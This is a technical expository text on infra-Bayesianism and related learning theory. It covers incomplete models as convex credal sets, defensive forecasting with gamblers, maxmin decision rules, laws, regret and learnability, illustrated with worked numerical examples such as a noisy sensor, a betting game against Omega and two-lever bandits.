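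By the closure property, every model that a program can compute from $\xi$'s forecasts is in the class, but it is unknown whether every model in the class can be computed from those forecasts. Kusum constructs another predictor whose forecasts are enough to compute every model in the class. It stores each probability $p$ that a hypothesis assigns as a forecast of $1/3 + p/3$, made after a history of some number of 1s followed by the first 0. Any sequence contains at most one such history, so at most one forecast along it changes, and the new predictor still dominates the class. A model's description length is the same, up to a constant, whether the program describing it uses the oracle or this predictor's forecasts.

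### What a single prior can do, and at what cost

These results weaken one argument for set-valued hypotheses, because a predictor with a single prior over complete models can learn the easily computed features of a complex environment. The partial rule appears only in the analysis, where $\nu$ uses the predictor's own forecasts for the parts of the sequence that the rule doesn't cover.

The drawback is that the normalized Solomonoff predictor and the reflective one are both at best limit-computable. A learner with limited resources also lacks the closure that Kusum needs, because a hypothesis that copies the learner would have to run it, and so would need more computation than the learner's hypothesis class allows.

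For a known, finite list of rules, the same idea needs no oracle. Suppose A now predicts only that even bits are 0, B predicts only that odd bits are 0, and each copies the mixture's forecast for the other bits. A third hypothesis treats all bits as fair coin tosses, and each of the three has a weight of 1/3. Copying the average does not change it, so this seemingly circular definition gives a definite forecast, which is the weighted average of the hypotheses that make their own prediction for that bit. On the sequence of zeros, the forecasts for 0 are now 0.75, 0.80, 0.88 and 0.92, and they tend to 1. The uncomputability therefore comes from covering all computable rules at once. A finite list avoids it, but someone has to choose which rules to include.

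Good forecasts can still lead to poor actions, as they did for the learner that applied Laplace's rule to the alternating coin. If a sequence always supplies the bit to which $\xi$ assigns the lower probability, the forecasts converge to 1/2 and are calibrated, but an agent that bets on the more probable bit loses every round in which the forecast is not exactly 1/2. Kusum's bounds, like the theorem on merging of opinions, do not cover actions that the agent never tries.

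## Incomplete models: a partial hypothesis as a convex set of distributions

Partial rules can also serve as the hypotheses themselves, as in Kosoy's 2017 paper on incomplete models. The first step is to work out which distributions a partial statement allows.

### From a statement to a set

A process that produces observations has a probability distribution $\mu$ over infinite sequences. A partial hypothesis is the set of all distributions for which a given statement about the process is true. The statement alone determines this set, so there is no need to choose a reference model or a radius.

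Take the rule that each even-numbered bit repeats the bit before it. For the first two bits, a distribution consists of four probabilities, for 00, 01, 10 and 11. The rule makes the probabilities of 01 and 10 zero and leaves the other two free, except that they must add up to 1. The set for this pair is therefore a line segment, which runs from certainty of 00 to certainty of 11. For whole sequences, the set is

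$$M = \{\mu : \mu(x_{2k} = x_{2k-1}) = 1 \text{ for every } k\}.$$

The set contains the process that picks each pair by a fair coin toss and every process that is certain to produce one particular sequence of pairs, including sequences that no program can generate.

In Kosoy's second example, each observation is 0, 1, 2 or 3, and the hypothesis is that the next one is odd. The probabilities of 0 and 2 are then zero, and the probabilities of 1 and 3 can take any values that add up to one. A complete model would have to specify those values.

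The third example has numbers in it. A sensor should report which of three states, 0, 1 or 2, a process is in, but with probability 0.3 it outputs a uniformly random symbol instead. If $q_i$ is the probability that the real state is $i$, the probability of reading $i$ is

$$p_i = 0.1 + 0.7\,q_i,$$

so $p_0$, $p_1$ and $p_2$ are all at least 0.1. Conversely, if three probabilities add up to 1 and are all at least 0.1, the values $(p_i - 0.1)/0.7$ are non-negative and also add up to 1, so some distribution of the real state would produce them. The condition $p_0, p_1, p_2 \ge 0.1$ therefore allows exactly the readings that this sensor could give, whatever process lies behind it.

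Each probability can range from 0.1 to 0.8. This set of distributions has the form of a contamination neighbourhood, with uniform noise as the reference model and $\varepsilon = 0.7$. An engineer can measure $\varepsilon$, which is the share of readings that report the real state. If the sensor failed 60% of the time, the range would be 0.2 to 0.6.

To check that the third set is convex, write the condition for whole sequences. After every history $\sigma$, each symbol $i$ must have a conditional probability of at least 0.1, which means that

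$$\mu(\sigma i) \ge 0.1\,\mu(\sigma).$$

Suppose $\mu$ and $\nu$ both satisfy this, and mix them with weights $\theta$ and $1-\theta$. Multiplying the two inequalities by the weights and adding them gives

$$\theta\mu(\sigma i) + (1-\theta)\nu(\sigma i) \ge 0.1\,[\theta\mu(\sigma) + (1-\theta)\nu(\sigma)],$$

which is the same condition for the mixture. The argument works because the condition is linear in the distribution, as Kusum notes for interval constraints in general. For instance, let $\mu$ always give the three symbols probabilities of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, let $\nu$ always give them 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8, and mix the two equally. After a first reading of 0, the weights become 8/9 and 1/9, and the mixture's next probabilities are about 0.72, 0.10 and 0.18.

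Some statements are true of a set of distributions that is not convex. "The tosses are independent, and the chance of heads is either 3/4 or 1/4" is true of only two distributions, and mixing them makes the tosses dependent. Kosoy remarks that one may as well add all the mixtures, because the main theorem holds for the larger set if it holds for the smaller one. The resulting convex set represents a weaker claim than the original statement.

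### One forecaster for many partial hypotheses

Let $\mathcal{H}$ be a countable family of partial hypotheses. A *forecaster* $F$ takes the first $n$ observations, $x_{\le n}$, and returns a distribution over all infinite sequences that begin with them. For each $M$ in the family, let $M_n(x_{\le n})$ be the set obtained by conditioning the members of $M$ on those observations and adding any limit points. Kosoy proves that a single forecaster exists such that, for every $M$ in $\mathcal{H}$ and every $\mu$ in $M$,

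$$\lim_{n \to \infty} d_n\bigl(F(x_{\le n}),\, M_n(x_{\le n})\bigr) = 0 \quad \text{with } \mu\text{-probability } 1,$$

where $d_n$ measures the distance from the forecast to the set. If the true process satisfies any hypothesis in the family, the forecasts almost surely approach what that hypothesis allows. A process can satisfy several partial hypotheses at once, and then the forecasts approach each of them. For instance, if the bits repeat in pairs and every tenth pair is 00, a family that contains both rules leads to forecasts that respect both.

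The distance is a version of the *Kantorovich–Rubinstein metric*. It is the largest difference between two distributions' expectations of any test function $f$ whose maximum size and steepness add up to at most 1. Steepness depends on the distance between sequences. For the repeated bits, Kosoy sets the distance between two futures to 1 if they differ in the next bit, 1/2 if they first differ in the bit after that, then 1/4, and so on. Two forecasts that agree about the next ten bits are therefore less than 0.001 apart. The scale has to restart at the present after each observation. Otherwise, the distance between any two forecasts would shrink toward zero simply because they agree about the growing past, and the theorem would be trivial.

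This is weaker than the convergence in Blackwell and Dubins's theorem on merging of opinions, which covers the whole remaining future. In that stronger sense, a fair coin and a coin with a 0.501 chance of heads have distributions over endless sequences that are as different as possible, because the long-run frequency of heads distinguishes them with probability 1. In Kosoy's metric, the distance between them is at most 0.002. For the repeated bits, convergence in Kosoy's metric implies that for any fixed $k$, the forecast probability that the pair $k$ pairs ahead will match tends to 1, but not that the probability of *all* future pairs matching tends to 1.

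### Approaching the set rather than the truth

The theorem guarantees that the forecasts approach the set $M$, but not that they approach the true distribution $\mu$. They cannot approach $\mu$ in general, because the odd-numbered bits might come from an adversary who always picks the bit the forecast makes less likely.

A forecaster may also learn nothing about differences within a set. Suppose the only hypothesis in the family is the set of all mixtures of the 3/4 coin and the 1/4 coin. Because of belief inertia, tosses never narrow this set, and the theorem would allow a forecast of 1/2 forever. If each coin is instead a separate hypothesis, a set with one member, the forecasts converge to the right coin's probability. Partial hypotheses avoid inertia only if the family includes hypotheses specific enough to capture what the learner should find out.

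Kosoy describes the setting as "partially realizable". Some hypothesis in the family must be true of the process, as in the realizable setting, but the process may otherwise be arbitrary and may even respond to the forecasts. If every set in the family has one member, the setting is the ordinary realizable one. If the only set contains all distributions, that hypothesis is always true but the guarantee is empty. Useful hypotheses lie between these extremes and are broad enough to be true but still constrain the process.

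The true process may therefore be more complex than any hypothesis. *New paper* (2018), an announcement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which supported the work, stresses that an agent can make predictions about environments at least as complex as itself.

### Gamblers and prices

Kosoy's proof treats a forecast as a list of prices. If the forecast gives an event probability $p$, gamblers may buy or sell, at price $p$, tickets that pay 1 if the event happens. According to the forecast, every such bet has an expected profit of zero. Each hypothesis has gamblers who bet only when the forecast violates it.

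Suppose the forecast assigns probability 0.04 to reading 1 of the noisy sensor, and a gambler for the sensor hypothesis buys tickets on reading 1 at that price. Each ticket is worth at least 0.1 under every distribution in the set, so the expected profit is at least 0.06 per ticket, whichever distribution is true. By the Hahn–Banach separation theorem, a bet like this exists whenever the forecast lies a positive distance from the set. A hyperplane then separates the forecast from the convex set, and it corresponds to a bet that has positive expected profit under every distribution in the set.

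The separation requires convexity, even though no agent here is taking a worst case. If the set for a single toss contained only 1/4 and 3/4 as the chance of heads, a forecast of 1/2 would lie outside it, but no bet on the toss would profit on average under both chances. Buying tickets on heads loses if the chance is 1/4, and selling them loses if it is 3/4.

The forecaster now needs prices at which the gamblers as a group cannot profit. Vovk, Takemura and Shafer's *Defensive Forecasting* gives a three-line proof that such prices exist for a single bit. Let $S(p)$ be the number of tickets on heads that the gamblers want at price $p$, with sales counted as negative, and suppose $S$ is continuous. If $S(p) = 0$ at some price, the forecaster names that price and there is no net bet. Otherwise, by continuity, $S$ never changes sign. If it is always positive, the forecaster names 1, and the gamblers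 pay 1 for tickets that pay at most 1. If it is always negative, the forecaster names 0, and the gamblers sell tickets for nothing.

The gamblers' bets must vary continuously with the price, because a gambler who bought at every price below 1/2 and sold at every price from 1/2 upward would leave the forecaster no safe price. This is the diagonal argument again, and continuity blocks it much as randomizing at the boundary does for a reflective oracle. The restriction applies only to the gamblers, so the true process may still respond discontinuously to the forecasts.

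For distributions over infinite sequences, Kosoy replaces the three cases with a fixed-point theorem. The theorem gives a forecast that puts all its probability on sequences where the gamblers' combined bet pays the most. The price of the combined bet then equals its highest possible payoff, so the bet makes no net profit on any sequence.

An example with two hypotheses shows how this leads to learning. Under the first, Bob shows heads with probability at least 0.6 in every round, and under the second with probability at most 0.3. At price $p$, the gambler for the first hypothesis buys $0.6 - p$ tickets on heads if $p$ is below 0.6, and the gambler for the second sells $p - 0.3$ tickets if $p$ is above 0.3. Their orders cancel at a price of 0.45, with each trading 0.15 tickets. If the true chance of heads is 0.6, the first gambler gains 0.15 × 0.15 = 0.0225 per round on average, and the second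 loses as much. If the second has a total budget of 1, it loses most of this in about 44 rounds. Its orders then have to shrink, and the price at which the two orders cancel rises towards 0.6.

The general proof also limits every gambler's losses. Since the group never profits and the others can lose only a limited amount, no gambler can gain without limit. But if a hypothesis is true, its gambler expects to gain at least a fixed fraction of the amount at risk, so betting substantial amounts forever would almost surely bring unlimited gains. The gambler must therefore run out of good bets, which happens only if the forecast gets close to the set. To combine infinitely many gamblers, Kosoy gives them weights that shrink fast enough to keep the total losses finite. Like a Bayesian's prior weights, these affect the earlier forecasts but not the guarantee in the limit.

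### Forerunners

The market comes from *logical induction*, a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or refuted them. For example, a logical inductor that can't efficiently compute a distant digit of pi learns to give a probability of about 10% to the claim that the digit is a 7. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) treats the probabilities as market prices and requires that no trader with a polynomial-time strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited loss. It constructs such prices with Brouwer's fixed-point theorem. Kosoy's theorem that one forecaster can withstand any countable family of gamblers corresponds to the existence theorem in the abridged version, *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017). Kosoy applies the method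 to random observations instead of logical facts, and adds the gamblers that represent partial hypotheses.

The fixed-point idea appeared earlier in defensive forecasting. Kosoy credits the version for single bits, but *Predictions as statements and decisions* attributes to Akimichi Takemura a more general lemma from 2004, which covers forecasts over any compact metric space. The main novelty of the 2017 paper is therefore how it uses convex sets.

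In a different line of work, *Using and combining predictors that specialize*, Freund, Schapire and colleagues studied experts that may "sleep", or make no prediction, in some rounds. For instance, an expert that classifies news articles might predict only when a certain word appears. Their algorithm averages the predictions of the experts that are awake and leaves the weights of the others unchanged. This is the same calculation as in the last section's finite list of rules, where each hypothesis copied the mixture whenever it had no prediction of its own.

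Kosoy notes that the repeated-bits rule would fit the sleeping-experts framework if only the next observation mattered. The other two examples would not, because a sleeping expert gives either a full prediction or none. The hypothesis that the next observation is odd leaves part of a single observation unpredicted, and the sensor hypothesis gives only lower limits. The older method gives a rate, which Kosoy's theorem does not. With 1,000 equally weighted experts, the method's total log loss over the rounds in which a given expert is awake exceeds that expert's by at most ln 1000, or about 6.9.

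### From forecasts to decisions

Kosoy's paper also leaves computation aside, and the fixed-point theorem shows only that suitable forecasts exist. An informal follow-up, *on the computational feasibility of forecasting using gamblers*, warns that finding the fixed point seems intractable in general, even with a modest number of gamblers that are each easy to compute. It suggests that gamblers for partial hypotheses may be an easier case, because their bets can come from the slope of a convex function that measures how badly the forecast violates the hypothesis. The forecaster then only has to minimize the sum of these functions. In the example with Bob, the price of 0.45 minimizes

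$$\tfrac12(0.6-p)^2 + \tfrac12(p-0.3)^2$$

between 0.3 and 0.6. The note leaves technical gaps, including the fact that Kosoy's distance is not differentiable. A forecast over sequences also has many coordinates, since ten bits can already come out in 1,024 ways.

The paper contains no decision rule, which is a larger gap for the question of where a maxmin agent gets its prior set. The hypotheses are sets of distributions, but the forecast is a single distribution. Suppose the forecaster gives each of the three sensor readings a probability of 1/3. This forecast satisfies the sensor hypothesis, so the gamblers for that hypothesis have no reason to bet. An agent that trusts the forecast would pay 0.20 for a ticket that pays 1 if the reading is 0. If the true probability of that reading is 0.1, the agent loses an average of 0.10 per ticket. The theorem allows these losses to continue forever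 if the sensor hypothesis is the only one in the family. A maxmin agent that used the whole set would value the ticket at 0.1 and decline to buy it.

The paper does not include actions either. As Appel and Kosoy pointed out in 2020, a set of distributions over sequences describes something that only outputs observations, but an agent also needs hypotheses about environments that respond to what it does. Laws are meant to provide these hypotheses.

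## Laws: partial hypotheses for an agent that acts

A forecaster satisfies a partial hypothesis by naming any distribution in its credal set. An agent has to compare acts, so it needs one number for each act, but a partial hypothesis usually gives only a range.

### From a range to a guarantee

Suppose an agent can take action *a* or action *b*, and the outcome will be bad, neutral or good. The agent knows only that the bad outcome has a probability between 0.1 and 0.3 under *a*, and that the bad and good outcomes are equally likely under *b*. The probability of the neutral outcome under *b* is unknown, so the probability of the bad one could be anything from 0 to 0.5.

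The bad outcome has reward 0, the good outcome 1 and the neutral outcome $n$, where $0 < n < 1$. The expected reward of action *a* is lowest, at $0.7n$, when the bad outcome has probability 0.3 and the neutral outcome 0.7. It is highest, at 0.9, when the bad outcome has probability 0.1 and the good outcome 0.9. If the bad and good outcomes each have probability $s$ under action *b*, its expected reward is $s + (1-2s)n$, which lies between $n$ and 1/2.

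| Reward for neutral | Expected reward of *a* | Expected reward of *b* | Maxmin choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.14 to 0.9 | 0.2 to 0.5 | *b* |
| 0.5 | 0.35 to 0.9 | exactly 0.5 | *b* |
| 1 | 0.7 to 0.9 | 0.5 to 1 | *a* |

The ranges overlap in every row, so the agent's knowledge does not determine which action is better. It does give a lower bound for each action, and the maxmin rule picks the action with the higher bound. The choice switches from *b* to *a* when $n$ passes 5/7.

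A reader of Appel and Kosoy's 2020 posts asked whether an agent has to compare worst cases, since it could compare best cases instead. An agent that compared best cases would make the opposite choice in every row. In the last row, it would choose *b* for a possible expected utility of 1 but might get only 0.5, while *a* guarantees at least 0.7. Kosoy replied that the purpose of the worst case is to obtain guarantees, and the best case gives none. In episode 14 of AXRP, she said that if the environment lies anywhere in the set, the agent gets at least the promised expected utility.

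An agent could instead seek a different guarantee by minimizing the most it could fall short of the better action, a rule called minimax regret. In the middle row, *a* can fall short of *b* by at most 0.15, while *b* can fall short of *a* by 0.4, so minimax regret picks *a* where maxmin picks *b*. Kosoy notes that minimax regret reduces to maxmin if the hypotheses may depend on the reward function. Still, the partial hypothesis alone does not imply maxmin. Maxmin follows if the agent also wants the highest reward that the hypothesis can guarantee.

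### What a law is

For an agent that acts more than once, a hypothesis has to cover whole courses of action. Let $\mu^\pi$ be the probability distribution over complete histories that results when an agent with policy $\pi$ interacts with environment $\mu$. A set of environments $E$ then gives each policy a credal set,

$$\Lambda_E(\pi) = \text{the smallest closed convex set containing } \{\mu^\pi : \mu \in E\}.$$

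A map $\Lambda$ from policies to credal sets of distributions over histories is a *law* if some set of environments generates it in this way. Appel and Kosoy originally used the term "belief function" for a broader class of such maps. Gelb calls laws "crisp causal laws" in the post sequence *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism*, which restates the theory mostly in terms of credal sets.

The *guaranteed value* of a law is

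$$V(\Lambda) = \max_{\pi} \min_{P \in \Lambda(\pi)} \mathbb{E}_P[U],$$

where $U$ is the total reward of a history. Appel and Kosoy imagine an adversary, *Murphy*, who sees the agent's policy and picks the worst distribution that the law allows. One reader worried that a maxmin agent would want to destroy resources so that Murphy could not use them. Appel answered that Murphy is only a name for the minimum in the formula. The agent would have a reason to destroy resources only if one of its hypotheses described a world where spare resources make worse outcomes possible.

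When every round offers the same choices, a law can be as simple as one credal set per action, like the two sets for *a* and *b*. An environment is consistent with such a law if, after every history, the distribution of the next observation lies in the set for the chosen action. Appel and Kosoy stress that the environment need not pick the same distribution each time and may react to the whole history. In their example of a household robot, fixed probabilities describe the robot's own movements and the objects it handles fairly well, but only a set of distributions can describe how the people around it behave, which may depend on how the robot has treated them.

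Different sets of environments can generate the same law. In the game where the agent names a colour and wins if the ball drawn has that colour, suppose the set contains one environment where the ball is always red and another where it is always black. A third environment, where the ball always has the colour the agent did not name, can be added without changing the law. If the agent names red, the ball is black, as in the second environment, and if it names black, the ball is red, as in the first. Neither policy can therefore reveal whether the third environment is in the set. Appel and Kosoy call the third environment a "chameleon environment", and it is their reason for treating the law, rather than the set of environments, as the hypothesis.

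If the agent can also name a colour by tossing a fair coin, it wins half the time in each of the first two environments and never in the third. Adding the third environment then changes the law and lowers the agent's guaranteed value from 1/2 to 0. Appel, Kosoy and Gelb therefore work with deterministic policies and treat a coin toss as an action whose result the agent observes. A law can then specify whether the coin is fair and whether the environment can respond to how it lands, and there is no need to assume that every agent has a private source of randomness.

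Laws can also come from leaving details out of a fuller model. Gelb's post on *crisp supra decision processes* uses the example of a tiger population that is either locally extinct or extant. Suppose a full model gives the population a 20% chance of dying out within a year if five tigers are left, and a 1% chance if there are a hundred. A *coarsening* of this model that records only whether any tigers survive has to allow every probability from 1% to 20%. The post explains that the agent can ignore the detailed dynamics, and that whatever the coarse model guarantees also holds in the full one.

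### A prior over laws

Up to this point, the agent has had one law and has applied ordinary maxmin to it. Infra-Bayesianism adds a second layer. The agent has a whole class of laws, often with an ordinary prior over them, and chooses the policy that achieves

$$\max_{\pi} \sum_i \zeta_i \min_{P \in \Lambda_i(\pi)} \mathbb{E}_P[U],$$

where $\zeta_i$ is the prior weight of law $\Lambda_i$. It takes the worst case inside each law and averages across laws.

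An example from the discussion of the 2020 posts shows the difference this makes. An agent is choosing between two levers, but a meteor might kill it at any moment. The levers are worth 0.6 and 0.4 if nothing unusual happens, and death is worth 0. If the agent puts both possibilities into a single credal set, each lever guarantees only 0, so the agent has no reason to prefer either. If it instead gives weight 0.95 to the law under which the levers work as usual and 0.05 to the law under which anything may happen, the levers are worth 0.57 and 0.38. The second law adds 0 to both values, so it doesn't affect the choice.

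This is also Kosoy's reply to a reader who pointed out that, in the worst case, he might have a stroke within seconds, and that nobody chooses policies on that basis. The agent can have a law that limits the probability of a stroke and can learn that this law holds. It assumes the worst case only for what its laws don't specify.

As Kosoy explained on AXRP, the two layers can be merged into a single credal set that leads to the same decisions. This set contains every distribution that can be formed by picking one distribution from each law's credal set and averaging them with the prior weights. In the meteor example, the merged set is a contamination neighbourhood, with the normal behaviour of the levers as the reference model and $\varepsilon = 0.05$. An infra-Bayesian agent is therefore still a maxmin agent of the kind that Gilboa and Schmeidler described. The two layers add an account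 of how its set arises from separate hypotheses and their weights.

If every credal set has only one member, each law is a single environment and the minimum has no effect, so the formula becomes the expected reward of an ordinary Bayesian. Aryal and colleagues checked this in four problems with two levers each. With matching random seeds, their infra-Bayesian agent and a Bayesian agent with the same hypotheses had identical regret curves.

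Which layer a possibility goes into can matter a great deal. In another experiment by Aryal and colleagues, one lever paid 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, and the agent did not know which was which. In risky worlds, the better-paying lever also had a small chance of losing 1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent put safe and risky worlds into one set with no weights. When 99% of worlds were risky, its median regret, measured against an agent that knew the true world, was 9.6. A Bayesian agent that assumed 1% of worlds were risky had a median regret of about 610, while one with the correct prior matched the infra-Bayesian agent. When 1% of worlds were risky, the infra-Bayesian agent's median regret was 39.6, compared with 0.4 for a Bayesian agent with the correct prior, because it kept avoiding a lever that was nearly always safe.

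### Regret and learning

The regret of a policy against a law is the law's guaranteed value minus what the policy itself guarantees:

$$\mathrm{Reg}(\pi, \Lambda) = V(\Lambda) - \min_{P \in \Lambda(\pi)} \mathbb{E}_P[U].$$

Regret is measured against an agent that knew the law from the start, and the law may leave out much of the truth. In a third experiment by Aryal and colleagues, lever 1 pays out with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, lever 2 with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8, and an unknown process picks both probabilities afresh each round. The guaranteed value is 0.4 per round, so an agent that always pulls lever 2 has zero regret, even if lever 1 in fact always pays with probability 0.7 and lever 2 with probability 0.4 and the agent misses 0.3 per round. The agent does not switch however well lever 1 has paid, because under this law past payments are no evidence about the next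 one.

A larger class of laws makes the agent aim for more reward. For example, the class could also include a second law, under which lever 1 pays with a probability of at least 0.6 in every round. Its guaranteed value is 0.6. If the second law is true as well, an agent with low regret against both must average close to 0.6, so it has to try lever 1 and keep pulling it while the results are consistent with the law. Appel and Kosoy point out that, in general, when several laws in a class are true at once, an agent with low regret against every law in the class will earn an average reward close to or above the highest value that the true laws guarantee.

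Learning is defined for an agent whose total reward is scaled to lie between 0 and 1, with later rewards discounted by a factor $\gamma$ per round. The agent becomes more patient as $\gamma$ approaches 1. A class of laws is *learnable* if we can choose a policy for each $\gamma$ so that the regret against every law in the class tends to 0 as $\gamma$ approaches 1. Some classes are not learnable, including any that contains both of Matolcsi's environments in which the first action determines all later rewards.

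Gelb's sequence includes a theorem that carries over from Bayesian learning. If a countable class of laws is learnable, and a prior gives every law in it positive weight, then the policies that are optimal under that prior learn the class. The guaranteed values do not depend on the policy, so maximizing the weighted sum of worst cases also minimizes the weighted average regret. Some policies bring this average to 0, because the class is learnable, a finite number of laws carry nearly all the weight, and the regret against the rest is at most 1. The optimal policies do at least as well. Regret is never negative, so the regret against one law is at most the average divided by that law's weight. For example, if the average is 0.001 and a law has a weight of 0.01, the regret against that law is at most 0.1.

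If the true environment is consistent with a law in the class, a patient enough agent can expect at least that law's guaranteed value, less a small regret. This holds even if the prior gives the environment itself zero probability and no program could simulate it. The prior weights affect how patient the agent has to be but not the limit. If the agent replaced each credal set with an average over its members, it would be a Bayesian again and would lose this protection.

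An agent that fixes its whole policy in advance needs only credal sets. If it instead updates on its observations, conditioning each distribution separately can make it abandon its own plan. To prevent this, Appel and Kosoy attach to each distribution a scale factor and a constant that represents the expected reward on branches the observations have ruled out. Kosoy acknowledged on AXRP that Gilboa and Schmeidler had already published an equivalent update rule.

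### The betting game against Omega

Gelb's main illustration of what laws can do is a betting game. It has two yes-or-no questions, A and B, and all four combinations of correct answers are equally likely. Omega, a powerful predictor, chooses which question to ask. The player may answer yes, answer no or decline. A correct answer earns $1.10 and a wrong one costs $1.

Bob is a Bayesian with a complete model of the game. He believes each of his answers has a probability of 1/2 of being right, so he expects to gain 0.05 dollars per round, and he plays. But Omega can foresee both the true answers and Bob's. Bob would be right about both questions only a quarter of the time, and in all other cases Omega asks one that he will get wrong. He therefore loses an average of 0.475 dollars per round (1/4 × 1.10 − 3/4 × 1 = −0.475).

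Ingrid is an infra-Bayesian. Her law specifies only that the four combinations are equally likely, and doesn't constrain how Omega picks the question. Suppose she plans to answer yes to both. In one distribution in her credal set, Omega asks B when the answer to A is yes and the answer to B is no, and asks A in the other three cases. She is right only when both answers are yes, so her expected loss is 0.475 dollars. Every other pair of answers has a similar worst case. Answering only one of the questions is slightly worse, because Omega can ask it exactly when she would get it wrong, which makes her expected loss 0.50 dollars. Declining guarantees 0, so Ingrid declines. She would play if a correct answer paid more than 3 dollars.

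Gelb calls Bob's predicament a Dutch book, a series of bets that each look fair but together ensure a loss. Bob still wins a quarter of the rounds, so a loss becomes practically certain only over many of them. Bob has to play because, whatever probability he gives to yes when he hears question A, either yes or no has a probability of at least 1/2, so the likelier answer seems to be worth at least 0.05 dollars. This holds for every joint distribution over the two true answers and Omega's choice, so a different prior over them would not help him.

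According to Gelb, Bob makes the ordinary causal assumption that his reply does not influence the true answer, which is correct in this game. His mistake is to assume that Omega also chooses the question independently of how he would reply. Omega's choice does depend on this, so being asked A is evidence about the answer to A, and what it indicates depends on Bob's policy.

A Bayesian who models Omega avoids the loss. If his model specifies which question Omega would ask under each policy, he can calculate that every pair of answers loses 0.475 dollars on average, and he declines, as Ingrid does. Gelb allows for this, but says that such a Bayesian must accept an odd causal structure. A Bayesian could also learn that Omega anticipates him. Suppose Bob initially gives this hypothesis a probability of 1/1000, and otherwise expects to be right half the time. He should stop playing once that probability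 exceeds about 0.095, which takes around 36 rounds and costs him about 17 dollars.

The game therefore shows only that a Bayesian loses if all his models treat Omega's choice as independent of his policy, not that using a single prior guarantees a loss. Omega's strategy here is simple enough for Bob to include in his hypothesis class. He might be unable to include a more complicated predictor's strategy, but Ingrid's law would stay the same because it contains nothing about the strategy.

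Ingrid would play under maxmin if she had a coin whose result Omega could not foresee. By tossing it to choose her answer, she would be right half the time whichever question Omega asked, which guarantees her 0.05 dollars. Without the coin she refuses, and this costs her 0.05 dollars per round if Omega in fact picks questions at random. To avoid that loss, she needs a second law in her class, under which Omega's choice is independent of the answers. She could then play until her record was too poor for that law to be plausible.

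### The reply to the charge of arbitrariness

In the discussion of the 2020 posts, a reader asked whether some aspect of reality ought to determine the agent's credal set. It seemed to him that the set was chosen to rationalize the agent's behaviour instead of being derived from the facts. Kosoy answered that a credal set is a claim about reality, namely that the true distribution lies inside it. The theory guarantees a lower bound on the agent's expected utility if the claim is true, but not otherwise.

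This changes how to read the disagreement between the two maxmin agents over the bet that costs 0.40 and pays 1. If their intervals for the chance of winning, [0.45, 0.55] and [0.35, 0.65], are laws about a repeated bet, they are two claims, and the wider is a coarsening of the narrower. An agent that knew the narrower law would accept the bet, so that law has a guaranteed value of 0.05 per round, while the wider law's guaranteed value is 0 because an agent that knew only that law would decline.

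An agent can include both of these laws in its class. If the chance of winning stays between 0.45 and 0.55, both laws are true, and low regret against the narrower one requires the agent to earn close to 0.05 per round in the long run. If the chance sometimes drops to 0.36, only the wider law is true, and the agent is guaranteed only not to lose much. The long-run guarantee therefore depends on which laws are true, whereas in the earlier theories it depended on how wide the agent's set was.

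## Whether the choice of laws is itself arbitrary

If a credal set is the content of a law, the objection that the choice of credal set is arbitrary also applies to the choice of laws. Someone has to choose which laws go into the agent's class and how much weight each one gets. Two agents with the same observations could have different laws, just as two maxmin agents could have different intervals.

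In 2022, a reader of an introduction to the theory asked whether the agent's set contains "every distribution that would be consistent with the agent's observations". The reader thought this would be nearly all distributions, and that an agent guarding against all of them would behave as if it lived in the worst possible world. Someone hesitantly conceded that non-realizability leaves no way to rule these distributions out, but added that the agent has many hypotheses, each with its own set and probability, so a law that allows nearly everything need not be the agent's only law.

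### Several laws true of one environment

Suppose an agent pulls one of two levers in each round, and each pull pays 0 or 1. Lever 1 always pays with probability at least 0.5 and lever 2 with probability at least 0.6. The exact probabilities vary from round to round in a way too complex to model. The agent's class contains three laws, all true.

| Law | What it allows | Guaranteed value per round |
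|---|---|---|
| Open law | Anything | 0 |
| Lever 1 law | Lever 1 pays with probability at least 0.5; lever 2 may do anything | 0.5 |
| Lever 2 law | Lever 2 pays with probability at least 0.6; lever 1 may do anything | 0.6 |

By the definition of regret, a policy's expected reward in an environment that satisfies a law is at least the law's guaranteed value minus the policy's regret against it. If several laws are true of the environment $\mu$, all of these bounds hold at once, so

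$$\mathbb{E}_{\mu^\pi}[U] \;\ge\; \max_{i \,:\, \Lambda_i \text{ true of } \mu} \bigl[\,V(\Lambda_i) - \mathrm{Reg}(\pi, \Lambda_i)\,\bigr].$$

If the learner's regret against each law is at most 0.02 per round, its expected reward is at least 0.58 per round. Without the lever 2 law, this guarantee drops to 0.48. With only the open law, the learner has no guarantee, even though the levers' rewards are the same in all three cases.

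Matolcsi's *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* describes an agent that achieves low regret in such problems. The agent pulls the lever with the highest average reward so far. It also keeps trying the other lever, but less and less often. Murphy could make lever 1 give high rewards for a while so that the agent prefers it. But after enough trials, the average for lever 2 is at least about 0.6, and the agent switches as soon as the average for lever 1 falls below that of lever 2.

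The open law does no harm here because every policy has zero regret against it, as with the law that allowed anything in the meteor example. The lever 1 law can cause a loss. If it were the only true law apart from the open one, each trial of lever 2 might earn 0 instead of 0.5, so a hundred trials in 10,000 rounds would lose the agent up to 0.005 per round. This loss vanishes in the long run if the trials become rare enough.

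False laws don't weaken the guarantee, because the bound for a true law depends only on the regret against that law. Including too many laws does slow learning, and may prevent it if some of them involve irreversible actions, while including too few may leave the agent with no useful guarantee. For an agent with a single prior set, enlarging the set can lower the worst-case value of an act but never raise it. Adding a law to a learnable class, by contrast, doesn't weaken the guarantee in the limit if the class stays learnable.

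Appel gave similar advice about hunches. A reader imagined a sequence whose even bits are fair coin tosses and whose odd bits come from another agent, who seems slightly more likely to choose 1. An agent with complete Knightian uncertainty about the odd bits would never bet on them, so it seemed unable to use the hunch. Appel answered that the agent can also have a more informative law, bet on the odd bits occasionally, and stop if it keeps losing. If each odd bit is 1 with probability at least 0.55, a one-dollar bet on 1 at even odds gains at least 0.10 dollars on average. If the hunch is wrong, the agent loses only a few trial bets.

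### Coarsening the truth

The agent needs at least one law that is both true and informative. A reader of Gelb's 2025 post on credal sets found it strange to average over laws with probabilities but take the worst case within each law. They also asked what could justify probabilities over the laws if the truth lies outside the hypothesis class.

Kosoy replied that the class "probably contains a non-trivial law that is a coarsening of the truth". She suggested obtaining the weights by starting from a simplicity prior over detailed hypotheses, even though no agent could compute with it, and replacing each hypothesis with a tractable law that coarsens it.

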